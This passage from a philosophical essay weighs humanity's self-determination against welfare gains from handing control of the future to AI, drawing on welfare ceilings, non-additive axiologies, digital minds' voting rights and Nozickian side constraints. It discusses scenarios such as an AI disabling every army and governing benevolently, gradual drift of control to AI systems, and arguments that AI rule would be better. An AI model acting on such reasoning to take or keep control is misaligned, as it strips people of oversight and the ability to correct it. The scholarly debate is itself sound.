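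Common-sense intuitions imply a lower ceiling than either figure. MacAskill has remarked that these intuitions are why people believe in a ceiling, and that they would make it very low on a cosmic scale, with common-sense utopia already more than halfway to it. If that utopia lasted five billion years, roughly until the Sun dies, and people lived for a century each, it would contain about 5 × 10¹⁸ lives. On either formula, the ceiling would be below 10¹⁹ good lives, and self-determination would be the deciding factor.

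A ceiling this low may protect self-determination too well. Under the first formula with a ceiling of 10¹², AI direction would be worth having on a planet of ten billion people if it slightly more than doubled everyone's welfare. But once the self-directed future contains about 4.6 trillion good lives, the distance left to the ceiling is less than P, so no improvement in welfare could make up for the loss of self-determination, even if it made everybody a million times happier. With 10³⁰ beings, average welfare in the self-directed future could also fall to a millionth of a good life without noticeably changing V. People who value self-determination may not want to defend it in a way that gives so little weight to how well anyone's life goes.

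### What would the ceiling apply to?

Moorhouse and MacAskill classify views about value to find out how hard it would be to reach a "mostly-great" future, meaning one at least half as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. They call a view easygoing if a wide range of likely futures would be mostly-great, and fussy if few would. Self-determination can matter most on easygoing views, because many good futures are then close in value.

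If value has no upper limit, it could grow in proportion to resources, or faster, or slower. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on proportional growth, which they consider the most plausible. They find this view very fussy, because humanity could reach a mostly-great future only by using most of the resources within reach, and using them in almost exactly the best way. They suspect that the best uses of resources produce far more value than nearly all others, just as a few cities are far larger than the rest.

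The most natural kind of ceiling, they think, is one on the value of the whole universe. The universe is vast, however, and may contain a great many other civilisations, so humanity can probably change its total value only slightly. A short enough stretch of a curve is almost straight, so within humanity's reach value would rise nearly in proportion to resources after all. (The stretch has to be short compared with the distance over which the curve bends. In the exponential formula that distance is K wherever one starts, so other civilisations don't straighten the curve unless K is large too.)

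One could instead put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. If this ceiling is extremely high, value is again nearly proportional to resources. If it is low enough to match common sense, much depends on how good and bad things combine.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to treat goods and bads separately. One adds up the goods and applies the ceiling, adds up the bads and applies whatever limit they have, then combines the results. A civilisation spread across the stars would easily get close to the ceiling for goods. But it would be so large that even very rare bad lives could add up to something enormously bad, and more goods could do little to make up for it. A mostly-great future would have to contain practically nothing bad, so this view is fussy as well. The problem is worse if badness has no limit. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical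 of a limit on badness, since additional years of a bad life don't seem to get any less bad.

The same problem affects self-determination. Suppose the limits on goods and bads are both 10¹², and AI direction would prevent some miserable lives that humans would allow, each as bad as a good life is good. Preventing about 10¹⁰ of them would make up for the loss of self-determination. Among 10³⁰ beings, this is one life in 10²⁰, the same as the original break-even gap, except that it is now a difference in how often lives go badly. If humans would prevent misery better than AI, the argument favours human control, but P still barely affects the verdict.

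A low ceiling is reliably easygoing only if it applies to the balance of goods minus bads. But then a million galaxies of bads could exactly cancel a million galaxies of goods, and adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange. They also object that any ceiling on the difference humanity makes violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some. They conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and rather implausible group. A ceiling on outcome value dependably protects self-determination only on much the same views.

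### Lives that nobody can affect

All these proposals start from a sum of welfare and then modify it, but someone could instead refuse to add up lives at all. A theory of value is additive if the value of a population is the sum of separate contributions from each life, as it is under totalism (also called total utilitarianism). Average utilitarianism, on which a population is as good as its average welfare, is not additive. Suppose ten billion people each have welfare 1. On this view, raising them all to 2 is better than creating any number of new people at 1.5. On a theory like this, the size of the future seems not to matter.

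Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that this appearance is often misleading. Nearly every choice leaves most of the universe as it was. Call the beings whose existence or welfare depends on the choice the foreground, and call everyone else the background. If the foreground has n beings with total welfare T, and the background has Z beings with average welfare c, then the average for the whole universe is

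(T + cZ)/(n + Z) = c + (T − cn)/(n + Z).

The choice can't affect c. If Z is large enough, n + Z is almost the same for every option, even when n differs a lot between them. The best option is therefore the one with the largest T − cn. A critical-level theory maximises the same quantity, because it counts each life by how far its welfare exceeds c. So average utilitarianism with a large background behaves like an additive theory.

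The background need not be very large for this to happen. In the example of the ten billion people, suppose the alternative is to create a hundred billion new people at welfare 1.5. Without a background, average welfare is 2 if the existing people benefit and about 1.45 if the new people are created, so benefiting the existing people is better. Creating the new people is better if there are also more than about 4.3 billion background beings with an average welfare of zero.

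Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other kinds of theory. In most cases, when the background population is large, these theories agree with an additive theory both on which population is better and on the relative sizes of differences in value.

| Theory | How it values a population | What it approaches with a large background |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Average welfare | Critical-level utilitarianism, with the background average as the critical level |
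| Variable-value views | Average welfare (or a function of it), times a factor that rises with population up to a limit | The same |
| Two-factor egalitarianism | Total or average welfare, minus a penalty for inequality | Usually prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off |
| Bounded rank-discounting | Total welfare with less weight on the better off, but never below a positive minimum | Total utilitarianism |
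| Geometric rank-discounting | The same, but with weights that shrink towards zero | A theory that gives the worse off absolute priority |

Geometric rank-discounting is the exception, because the theory it approaches isn't additive in the ordinary sense. But it also has an implication that Tarsney and Thomas call crazy: depending on who else exists, adding one excellent life can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives would compensate.

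Tarsney and Thomas are confident that the real background population is large compared with the present human population. Assuming 10¹¹ wild mammals at any time and one death a year for every ten of them, they estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Counting a mouse as a fiftieth of a being would still leave about 10¹⁶. These numbers are tiny next to 10³⁰ future beings, so they appeal to life elsewhere to get a larger background. The whole universe appears to be at least a hundred times the size of the part that humanity could reach, so if civilisations arise in many places, at least 99 per cent of them should be out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas call this hypothesis entirely speculative.

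Even if the aliens exist, the theorems don't settle whether to accept a handoff. The theories in the table evaluate a population by its welfare alone, so a person who cares about self-determination has to add P separately. The absolute size of a difference in welfare then matters as well as its size relative to other differences. Suppose she accepts average utilitarianism about welfare and values self-determination as much as an increase of 0.01 in the average. If humanity's 10³⁰ descendants are alone, a welfare gap of 0.1 raises the average by 0.1, so she should accept the handoff. If there are a hundred times as many beings elsewhere, the same gap raises the average for the universe by only about 0.001, so she should reject it. A larger background population therefore makes self-determination more important to her decision.

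She gets a different answer if she measures self-determination in lives. Welfare equal to ten billion good lives also raises the universal average by less when there are more aliens, so P shrinks by the same proportion as the gain from AI direction. The comparison is again between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁹, and the gain from AI direction far outweighs self-determination whether or not the aliens exist. Measuring self-determination in lives is natural if people judge its value by asking how much welfare they would give up for it. But those judgements come from familiar cases on Earth, and it isn't clear that they apply to a universe full of aliens.

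Most people would find it odd for the aliens to matter at all. Beckstead and Thomas raise this as a general objection to timid theories. If value has a ceiling and enough wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty today might have only trivial value. They also give a case involving probabilities. Suppose another galaxy may contain some number of good lives, whatever anyone does here. One option creates a trillion times that number of lives here if the distant lives exist, and none otherwise. The other creates only that number here, and only in an event that is less than a trillionth as likely and in which the distant lives don't exist. The first option offers a trillion times as many lives with over a trillion times the probability, yet any timid theory will sometimes imply that it is no better. Russell's *On Two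 Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this as an argument for fanaticism, a view much like recklessness.

A person could try to avoid this by counting only the beings she can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that the reason to help anyone is that it makes the world better, and it is hard to see why improving part of the world should count if the whole gets worse. The restriction also puts people with the same values in conflict when they act at different times. In one of their examples, two people want the highest average welfare among those still to come. The earlier one knows that the later one will ignore anybody who has already died. She therefore creates a slightly unhappy person who will still be alive when the later one chooses, because that person's presence will lead the later one to create three happy people instead of one happier person. Both would have preferred the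 three happy people without the unhappy one.

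## Does the value of self-determination grow with the number of people?

A ceiling on the value of welfare would keep it from outgrowing the value of self-determination. Someone who finds such a ceiling implausible can instead let the value of self-determination grow with the number of people. On this view, sharing in the government of one's world is good for each person who does it, much as health is, so a larger future contains more self-determination as well as more welfare. The arithmetic so far has excluded this possibility by fixing P at ten billion good lives, however many beings there were.

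### Four ways of counting

As before, N beings live in each future, average welfare in the self-directed one is w, and the AI-directed future is better when gNw exceeds P. The result depends on how P changes with N, and there are at least four possibilities.

Self-determination could be a single good that belongs to humanity as a whole, in which case its value P is a fixed amount P₀. It could instead be worth a constant amount p to each of N people, so that P = Np. Each person's share could also shrink as the group grows. If one person making every decision alone would get k, each of N people might get k/N, and P would stay at k. Or perhaps only the M people alive at the handoff count, because they are the ones who give up control, and then P = Mp.

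With a constant amount for each member, the AI-directed future is better when gNw > Np. N cancels, which leaves

g* = p/w.

In the table, w is 1 and self-determination is assumed to be worth 5 per cent of a good life to each of today's ten billion people, so all four models start from the same total of 5 × 10⁸ good lives.

| How the value scales | Total (P) | Break-even gap | Gap with 10¹⁰ beings | Gap with 10³⁰ beings |
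|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed good for the whole group | P₀ | P₀/(Nw) | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| Constant good for each member | Np | p/w | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Good for each member that shrinks as 1/N | k | k/(Nw) | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| Good only for people alive at the handoff | Mp | Mp/(Nw) | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻²² |

The value of self-determination grows in proportion to the population only if it is a constant good for each member. If it were worth 5 per cent of a good life for each of 10³⁰ beings, it would be worth 5 × 10²⁸ good lives in total, while an AI that raised average welfare by 1 per cent would add 10²⁸. The AI would have to improve lives by more than 5 per cent to outweigh self-determination, just as it would on Earth. Someone who holds this view no longer has to reject a large improvement for one planet while accepting an imperceptible one for the universe.

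The amount per member has to stay very nearly constant, though. Suppose it falls only tenfold every time the population grows ten-billion-fold. Between 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰ beings it falls a hundredfold, and the break-even gap drops from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Better lives also shrink the gap. If lives in the self-directed future are a hundred times as good as a good life today, while p is still 5 per cent of a good life today, the gap is again 0.05 per cent. Some of the increase in w would probably raise p too, since a person who lives longer also shares in government for longer, but more intense happiness wouldn't raise p.

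### More lives instead of better ones

The result changes if the two futures hold different numbers of beings. Let the self-directed future hold S beings and the AI-directed future A beings, with the same average welfare w in both. The self-directed future is worth S(w + p) and the AI-directed future Aw, so the AI-directed future is better when

A/S > 1 + p/w.

If p is 5 per cent of w, an AI-directed future needs only 6 per cent more beings to outweigh the value of self-determination. If the AI-directed future holds 10³⁰ beings and the self-directed one 10²⁰, p would have to be about ten billion times w to make up the difference, and nobody values a say in government that highly. A constant p therefore protects self-determination when an AI would improve lives, but gives it almost no protection when the AI would create many more of them.

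Such a difference isn't far-fetched. Humans might settle a small part of the galaxy and stop, whereas Bentham's Bulldog imagines AIs using the resources of space to create as many happy digital minds as possible. On person-affecting views, there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, so this advantage would disappear. There would presumably be no reason to create extra self-governing people either, so the value of self-determination would also stop growing with the population. The reply would still hold, because if only the people who will exist in both futures count, each of them gets w + p in one and w(1 + g) in the other, and the break-even gap is still p/w. The reply therefore works best for someone who doesn't think a bigger population is better in itself, but that person already had little reason to be impressed by the size of the universe.

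### Does each person's share shrink?

Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* (1762) that liberty declines as the state grows. In a state of ten thousand citizens, each holds a ten-thousandth of the sovereign authority while remaining wholly subject to it. With a hundred thousand citizens, each is just as subject to the law but has a tenth of the influence over it. People who already have the vote sometimes resist extending it for this reason. *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024) includes an essay on whether living near one another is a good reason for people to share an electorate. The essay opens with the example of middle-class Britons, who won the vote in the nineteenth century and were then reluctant to dilute it by extending it to others.

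In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, the political philosopher Anna Stilz points out that each voter in a global democracy would have negligible influence, because they would share power with seven billion others. She compares this to a large group of friends voting at dinner on what one of them will eat. That friend is autonomous if she chooses her own meal, but not if she only has one vote on it.

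If self-determination mattered only for the personal influence it gives each person, it would have little value even at Earth's population. Suppose, very generously, that ruling the whole world alone would be worth a million good lives to the ruler. Divided equally among ten billion people, that influence would be worth a ten-thousandth of a good life to each. A benevolent dictator would then be worth having if he raised everyone's welfare by just over 0.01 per cent. Someone who thinks today's large democracies have substantial value in themselves therefore can't accept the 1/N model.

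Lovett and Zuehl reject what they call the individual proportionality premise, that people author a law only in proportion to their own influence on it. On their account of joint authorship, a law is the citizens' own work when their shared intentions bring it about, so the relevant influence is that of the whole group sharing the intention. Adding people usually makes the group more powerful. Each member still needs some influence, but a tiny amount is enough, just as every atom in a thrown brick contributes a little to breaking the window.

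They consider the objection that, if people lose no autonomy by sharing a decision with millions of others, a country could seemingly vote on whom each citizen marries without making her any less autonomous. They answer that she would often lose the vote, and that even when she won she could easily have lost, whereas a choice she makes alone is secure. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that sharing a decision makes each person's authorship less secure. Most of that loss comes early, however. Someone who goes from deciding alone to being one voter in a thousand loses nearly all her power to secure the result, so she has little left to lose when the thousand become a trillion. If p falls in this way, it soon levels off, and a constant p is about right for any large population.

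Kapelner (2021), in *Ruling together*, gives another reason to doubt that a vote is a small share of personal control. Consent is important to running one's own life because it is decisive, as when a person refuses a marriage or a job and so settles the matter by herself. A vote isn't meant to settle anything alone, so he denies that it is a diluted form of consent. He also thinks that arguments from autonomy fail to explain democracy's value. He finds that value in a relationship of mutual service, in which citizens shape the basic rules of their society for one another's good. If this were a separate good for every pair of citizens, the total would grow with the square of the population, which is faster than welfare grows. But Kapelner ties its importance to the close interdependence of modern societies, and people in separate galaxies would hardly depend on one another.

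A larger population can also reduce authorship by increasing disagreement. Lovett and Zuehl accept that people don't author the policies they vote against, and that a larger community usually contains more disagreements. People who disagree about details can still author a policy's general outline. Britons who argue over whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service may all intend it to exist. But a civilisation of 10³⁰ beings might agree on little beyond vague generalities, and authoring those may be worth much less to each of them.

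Distance makes this worse. On Lovett and Zuehl's definition, people share an intention only if most of them would adjust what they do to what they expect of the others. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so people spread across it could hardly plan anything together. They could still govern themselves in many separate communities, and the total value of self-determination would keep growing with the number of people. Stilz, like Lovett and Zuehl, sees advantages in smaller political units. But the self-determination would then belong to each community rather than to humanity as a whole, and an AI that handled only the relations between communities might leave most of it intact.

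### Living under institutions one endorses

In an interview, *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, Stilz gives a different account of what self-determination gives each person. She says it helps to keep people who cooperate politically from being alienated from the institutions that rule them. She thinks people are self-determining when their institutions reflect a shared political will, meaning that they want to cooperate politically and broadly agree on how to do it, even if they disagree with some decisions. For example, she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled the department, even in favour of her own candidate.

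Individuals suffer alienation, and a person doesn't become more alienated because more people share her commitments. Stilz's account therefore fits a constant p fairly well, although she adds that other concerns can outweigh self-determination. Neither her account nor joint authorship fits the idea that self-determination is a fixed good for the whole group. Lovett and Zuehl object to treating "The People" as an agent with a will of its own, because it is mysterious how that agent's autonomy would serve any citizen's interests. People who speak of humanity deciding its own future may have such an agent in mind. If so, their model is one of those on which the size of the universe makes self-determination negligible.

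But Stilz's account also makes a handoff easier to accept, because she doesn't think self-determination requires voting. A people might agree, after free deliberation, that their monarch is especially wise, and defer to her judgement from day to day. Stilz thinks they would be as self-determining as in a democracy if the monarch's decisions reasonably elaborated their shared commitments and they could withdraw their authorisation. If an AI took the monarch's place, people might lose no self-determination in a handoff that they endorsed and could reverse. The value of self-determination would still grow with the population, but people would keep it, so any welfare gap above zero would justify the handoff.

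Lovett and Zuehl would still see a loss. They discuss a small community that could easily remove its ruling elders. Its members author the fact that the elders rule, but they don't author the policies unless they also determine what the elders do.

### People born after the decision

Using a constant p means counting every future person as sharing in self-determination, which is doubtful if an early generation permanently settles the course of civilisation. Lovett and Zuehl think authorship depends on having a range of acceptable options. The forced labourers who built the pyramids weren't their joint authors, because they could not coordinate on doing anything else. People born a million years from now under a constitution that nobody can amend would be in a similar position, even if humans had written it.

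In that case only the founding generation would be authors, and the total would be Mp, as in the last row of the table. With ten billion founders and 10³⁰ later people, the break-even gap would fall to 5 × 10⁻²². If later people kept even a thousandth of the founders' value, the gap would be about 0.005 per cent.

People can inherit a settled way of life and still decide their own future. Every generation starts with laws it didn't write, and most people would still say that a country governs itself if it can change them. But the power to change course has to be real, so locking in today's human values to protect humanity's self-determination would deprive later people of much of it.

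People born under AI direction would have no control to lose, but decolonisation suggests that lacking it would still be bad for them, so this is not a reason to count only the people alive at the handoff. Most ordinary people regard the liberation of colonial peoples as a moral triumph, as Stilz (2015) notes in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, and many of those liberated had lived under colonial rule all their lives. If it was good for them to gain a self-government they had never had, then going without it is also bad for people who are born without it.

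### Is self-determination already part of welfare?

If self-determination is good for each person, it seems to be part of her welfare. A defender of the objection can then say that the welfare gap already includes it, so adding Np counts it twice.

Whether this is right depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose w is 1, p is 0.05, and AI direction raises welfare by 8 per cent, not counting the good of deciding for oneself. With that good included, the average is 1.05 in the self-directed future and 1.08 in the AI-directed one, a gap of about 2.9 per cent. Someone who compared this with the break-even gap of 5 per cent would wrongly reject the handoff, because she would be counting self-determination twice. She should compare 8 per cent with 5 per cent, or 2.9 per cent with zero, and both comparisons favour the handoff. To prevent this mistake, "welfare" has excluded the good of deciding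 throughout.

The opposite mistake is to treat longer lives, better health and more interesting work as proof that welfare would be higher under AI direction. If welfare includes self-determination, those benefits have to be worth more than p to the average person, and multiplying both sides by 10³⁰ doesn't help to show that they are.

Treating self-determination as part of welfare weakens its supporters' case, however, because enough of the other goods in a life can then make up for its loss. Bentham's Bulldog expects the best AI-directed futures to be more than ten times as valuable as one that humans muddle through. If AI direction made the average life ten times as good, a share in self-government would have to be worth nine times everything else in a person's life to justify refusing. Lovett and Zuehl's examples suggest that people lose something when a perfect algorithm replaces their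 legislature, but not that they lose that much.

### Counting digital minds

The number of people affected can also be a reason to favour AI direction. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future beings to be digital, so if humans keep control and give digital minds no political rights, almost everybody will have no say. He therefore guesses that total disenfranchisement would fall if AIs had more power. He thinks one of the more promising ways to hand over control is to give digital minds economic and political rights, since their numbers would eventually let them make nearly all the decisions. He considers this fully in line with the liberal tradition.

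If only a fraction f of all beings share in government, P becomes fNp and the break-even gap becomes fp/w. With a quadrillion digital minds for every human, f is about 10⁻¹⁵ under human rule. If p is 5 per cent of w, the gap is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The reply from numbers therefore supports human control only if humans are a sizeable part of the population. Giving digital minds the vote would bring the gap back to 5 per cent, but nearly all the voters would then be AIs.

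The number of digital minds is a much better reason to give them votes than to let wise AIs rule. If a few exceptionally virtuous AIs made the decisions, ordinary digital minds would have no more say than humans, and almost everyone would be disenfranchised. Bentham's Bulldog favours handing control to AIs largely because they could be wiser and more virtuous than people, which is no reason to let every digital mind vote.

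He also says that humans might ignore digital minds' interests altogether, which would disenfranchise them far more deeply than leaving them out of elections. But if that made digital minds miserable, the welfare gap would already include their misery, and counting it again as disenfranchisement would be another case of double counting. Such treatment could still affect p. Lovett and Zuehl are open to the idea that a morally bad life is worse for being self-authored, and that self-government can be regrettable when people use it to make objectionable decisions. If humans governed galaxies of digital minds cruelly, the value of human authorship might be zero or negative.

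Bentham's Bulldog argues that if there are very many digital minds, the only way to prevent a handoff is to deny them the vote. Humans could avoid this dilemma by creating fewer of them, since minds that never exist aren't denied a vote. But that would forgo whatever value the extra lives would have had, and a constant p can't make up for a large difference in population.

If the digital minds do exist, there is a good case for giving them a say. Contributors to Fung and Gray discuss two principles, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say and that everyone subject to the laws should. Digital minds living under human laws would qualify under both. Stilz rejects the principle that everyone affected should have a vote. Harvard's decision to turn away 35,315 applicants in 2016 mattered to them, but she doesn't think they should have had a say in it. Digital minds who spent their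 whole lives under human rule would be more like persistently alienated minorities, for whom she often favours greater autonomy, than like rejected applicants.

Stilz also gives an example in which equal votes would have taken self-determination away. Suppose that after 1945 the United States had annexed its occupation zone in Germany, and the American majority had then won a referendum held across the combined territory. She thinks the annexation would have been illegitimate even though each German's vote counted as much as each American's. Humans could object on the same grounds if newly created minds outvoted them by a quadrillion to one. Stilz's usual remedy is separate institutions, where these are feasible and just to others.

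It also matters who creates the voters. Lovett and Zuehl think people whose convictions come from manipulation are poorly placed to author their own lives. If a company made a trillion minds designed to share its political aims, it would add a trillion votes but perhaps very little self-determination. This is a weak reason to deny those minds the vote, because Lovett and Zuehl also think that people may be owed democracy whether or not their aims are authentic. It is a better reason to ask how voters came by their views before multiplying p by their number.

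## Can self-determination be a constraint that large benefits do not override?

A ceiling on welfare limits how much value can be weighed against self-determination, and counting every member's share of self-determination gives it more weight. Someone could instead treat self-determination as a constraint and deny that it should be weighed against welfare at all. She can concede that the AI-directed future is better by 10²⁸ good lives and still hold that nobody may bring it about by taking control away from people. The objection then fails only at its last step, the inference from what is better to what humanity ought to do.

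### How a constraint differs from a very large value

Robert Nozick set out the idea of a side constraint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose a company could take control of the world and hand it to a benevolent AI. If taking control is merely bad, the company should subtract some amount P from the value of doing it and then compare totals. If there is a constraint against it, the company should rule out every option that involves taking control and choose the best of the rest. Raising the population from 10¹⁰ to 10³⁰ makes the excluded options more valuable but doesn't make them permissible. Even a very large P isn't equivalent to a constraint, because a large enough gain in welfare will exceed it.

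Nozick believes in constraints because people are separate. A person who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more later, and she is the one who benefits. Nozick argues that society can't justify sacrificing some of its members for the rest in the same way, because there are only individuals, and no larger being that suffers the loss and enjoys the benefit. Sacrificing one person for the others just uses him. If Nozick is right, it makes no difference that the beneficiaries of a handoff might number 10³⁰, since they don't combine into one person whose gains make up for the losses.

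As in the example of slavery, a constraint doesn't require anyone to minimise violations overall. A developer who expects a rival to seize control next year therefore can't justify seizing it first by arguing that the rival would be worse, though she may try to stop the rival in other ways. Ruling out this excuse is useful when several companies are racing, because each of them could make it. But it also makes constraints look paradoxical, since someone who thinks seizures of power are terrible seems to have a reason to commit one to prevent two.

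### What would the constraint forbid?

A plausible version of the constraint is that no person, company, government or AI system may take control of humanity's main decisions, or transfer it to anyone else, without the consent of the people who have it now.

Under this constraint, developers may not release a system that they expect to take over, and governments may not sign away powers that citizens only lent them. Whether an AI can have such a duty itself depends on whether it is an agent. If it is more like Lovett and Zuehl's algorithm, which coerces nobody, only the people who build and run it have the duty. The constraint doesn't cover handing over air traffic control, because that is not one of the main decisions about humanity's course, though a great many transfers of that size might together amount to such a decision.

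It is harder to say who could waive the constraint. One person can't waive it for everybody, and eight billion people will never agree unanimously. A majority vote is the obvious alternative, but it differs from consent in the way Kapelner pointed out when discussing marriage: consent settles the matter for the person who gives it, whereas a voter can lose. If the constraint protects each individual, a referendum that approves a handoff by 70 per cent takes control from the other 30 per cent against their will. One could answer that each person only ever had a share in a joint decision, which includes the risk of losing a fair vote. That answer works less well for a vote to abolish voting than for an ordinary election, because the losers of an election can hope to reverse the result at a later one.

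People who don't exist yet can't consent to a permanent handoff, which would leave them without control. Following Estlund's distinction between authorising and alienating, the constraint could allow a vote to appoint an AI only if later generations could dismiss it.

### Losing control without a violation

If a company's AI disabled every army overnight and then governed benevolently, that would plainly violate the constraint. If humanity instead voted for the same AI to govern after a long and honest debate, and kept the right to dismiss it, that would not violate the constraint, at least if a majority can waive it.

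Suppose instead that control passes to AI systems gradually, through many small decisions. Companies replace their managers with AI systems because the systems do better work. Ministers follow AI advice because it is good, and voters prefer ministers who follow it. Each step is lawful, everyone it affects agrees to it, and anyone could reverse it at the time. After sixty years, the AI systems make all the main decisions, and no human understands the economy well enough to overrule them.

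Nobody has taken control without consent, so nobody has violated the constraint. Yet humanity has lost as much self-determination as in the overnight coup, and possibly more than in the vote, after which people could still dismiss the AI. The constraint forbids taking control without consent, but it doesn't prevent humanity from losing control in other ways.

To rule out the gradual drift as well, someone could add a duty to preserve humanity's control. But preserving control is a goal that people have to weigh against their other goals. Those would include securing the benefits of good management across 10³⁰ lives, so the arithmetic would apply again.

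She could instead extend the constraint so that it forbids contributing to a drift, but no single company makes a noticeable difference. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, discusses this as the problem of collective harm, in which people together do great damage, as with climate change, although no individual act seems to matter. One could treat the whole group as an agent with duties of its own, but Heikkinen notes that such accounts face difficult problems. It would also be odd to blame humanity as a group in this case, since it would be wronging itself with its own consent.

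### Do high stakes change what one ought to do?

Many people think that even a constraint that applies gives way when enough is at stake. In the debate about the long-term future, the most prominent argument of this kind is in Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. The original 2019 version relied on what Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* calls the Stakes Principle, which holds that when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives (permissions to give one's own interests extra weight) tend to be insignificant in comparison, so one ought simply to do whatever is best. If the principle is true, a constraint on taking control does not rule out doing so for a gain of 10²⁸ good lives.

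The revised paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), uses a more cautious principle. It holds that one ought to choose a near-best option when all of the following are true:

- The "axiological stakes" are very high, which means that some options are far better than others.
- There are "no serious side-constraints".
- The personal prerogatives are "comparatively minor".

Greaves and MacAskill then argue that the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions. They mainly mean how to spend money on doing good and which career to choose. Giving to one charity instead of another doesn't violate anyone's rights, so they conclude that people ought to do what is near-best for the far future.

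The second condition makes a large difference to the handoff. If there is a serious constraint against taking control of humanity's future, the revised principle has no implications for an AI or a company that could do it. Greaves and MacAskill consider whether their view might justify atrocities, and take as their example the guillotine in the French Revolution, which may have helped to make the world more liberal. They think not. Where constraints are that serious, they find something close to absolutism much more plausible. They add that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. A company planning a benevolent coup could likewise ask for permission first. (Whether a legitimate vote is worth waiting for depends partly on what the delay would cost.)

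But a supporter of self-determination still has to show that this constraint is a serious one. Greaves and MacAskill say that large benefits do override lesser constraints, and they mention the common objection to Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life. Taking away a person's vote is worse than lying to her but not as bad as torturing her. Taking it away from everyone on Earth forever seems closer to torture, but partly because of the number of people involved, and those who argue that astronomical stakes outweigh self-determination can point to far more people.

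The revised principle also applies to the voters. The constraint forbids others to take control from humanity without consent, but it leaves open whether humanity should consent. If a majority can waive the constraint, voting yes in a referendum on a handoff doesn't violate it, and the stakes are astronomical. If each voter's personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, she ought to vote yes. She could object that giving up self-government for good is a major sacrifice, but this is less convincing because her own life would improve under the AI. On the earlier assumption that a share in self-government is worth 5 per cent of a good life, anyone who expected to gain more than that in health and happiness would be making no sacrifice overall. So even if the constraint is absolute, the original objection still applies to how people should vote.

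### Jones and the World Cup

Mogensen argues that the Stakes Principle is false in its original form. He takes "high stakes" to mean that a lot of value is at stake, because if it meant stakes high enough to make constraints insignificant, the principle would be true by definition and nobody could tell when it applies.

His counterexample is a well-known case from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup broadcast with an hour left. Many people think we should rescue Jones no matter how many people are watching. But each viewer's enjoyment has some value, so with enough viewers the total value can be arbitrarily large.

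A defender of the principle could say that rescuing Jones produces the better outcome, so the stakes favour him. Mogensen answers with a sequence of cases. Relieving a large number of people whose pain is slightly less intense than Jones's would be better than relieving Jones, and relieving an even larger number whose pain is slightly less intense than theirs would be better still. After enough steps, the people are merely annoyed at missing some football. If A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then sparing enough viewers from annoyance is better than rescuing Jones.

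Mogensen denies that the same sequence shows one ought to leave Jones where he is, because "ought to do this rather than that" doesn't carry over from pair to pair in the same way. In his example, one ought to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person rather than let it kill five. One ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone in front of it, even if that person would survive with injuries so severe that her life is barely worth living. But suppose the person on the side track is also the person one could push. Then it isn't true that one ought to kill her with the train rather than push her, since pushing is better for her and worse for nobody.

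The argument is persuasive against the principle as stated in 2019, and Mogensen needs only the weaker claim that one *may* rescue Jones. It doesn't touch the revised principle so directly, because a defender could classify a duty to rescue someone in agony as a serious constraint. (That stretches the term, which usually refers to harming people rather than failing to help them.)

### Limits on adding up small claims

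The case of Jones suggests that small benefits to many people don't always add up to a reason to neglect one person's urgent need. Heikkinen builds a more general argument on this idea. On a fully aggregative view, enough small claims always outweigh a large one. On a non-aggregative view they never do, and one should satisfy the strongest individual claim. On a partially aggregative view, claims add up only when they are close enough in seriousness. This view would favour saving ten people from severe disability over saving one from death, but not curing any number of headaches over saving a life.

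In one of Heikkinen's examples, Lisa has a million dollars to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. Heikkinen thinks that someone who adds up effects over the long-term future must choose the foundation, while people with either of the other views would save the life. In a more extreme case, letting one person die would ensure that nobody in the history of the universe ever breaks a nail. The Stakes Principle implies that one should let the person die if this would prevent enough broken nails.

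This is a good reply to the most striking version of the argument for a handoff, in which an extra thirty trillionths of a second of good life for each being makes up for the loss of self-determination. Nobody has a serious claim to so small a benefit. Anyone who limits aggregation can therefore ignore such benefits, however many people receive them, and keep a share in self-government for those who would otherwise lose it.

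But the reply works only when the benefit to each person is small. If an AI would make lives 10 per cent better, each future person who lives to a hundred would gain the equivalent of ten good years. If self-government is worth 5 per cent of a good life, it is worth only about five years to her. On a partially aggregative view, these claims are close enough in size to be added together, and far more of them favour the AI. A non-aggregative view also favours the AI, because the larger individual claim is on its side.

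Supporters of self-determination could discount the claims of future people because those claims are uncertain. Heikkinen does this by judging each person's claim by their prospects before the outcome is known, and defends the approach with an example from Johann Frick. Suppose a million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine would fail to protect 10,000 of them, but nobody knows which. The other would protect everyone except 10,000 identifiable children with a certain gene, whom it would kill. Either way 10,000 children die, but it seems clearly better to give every child a 1 per cent risk of death than to choose a vaccine that is certain to kill some of them. If claims depend on prospects, a possible person who will probably never exist has only a tiny claim to a better life under AI direction.

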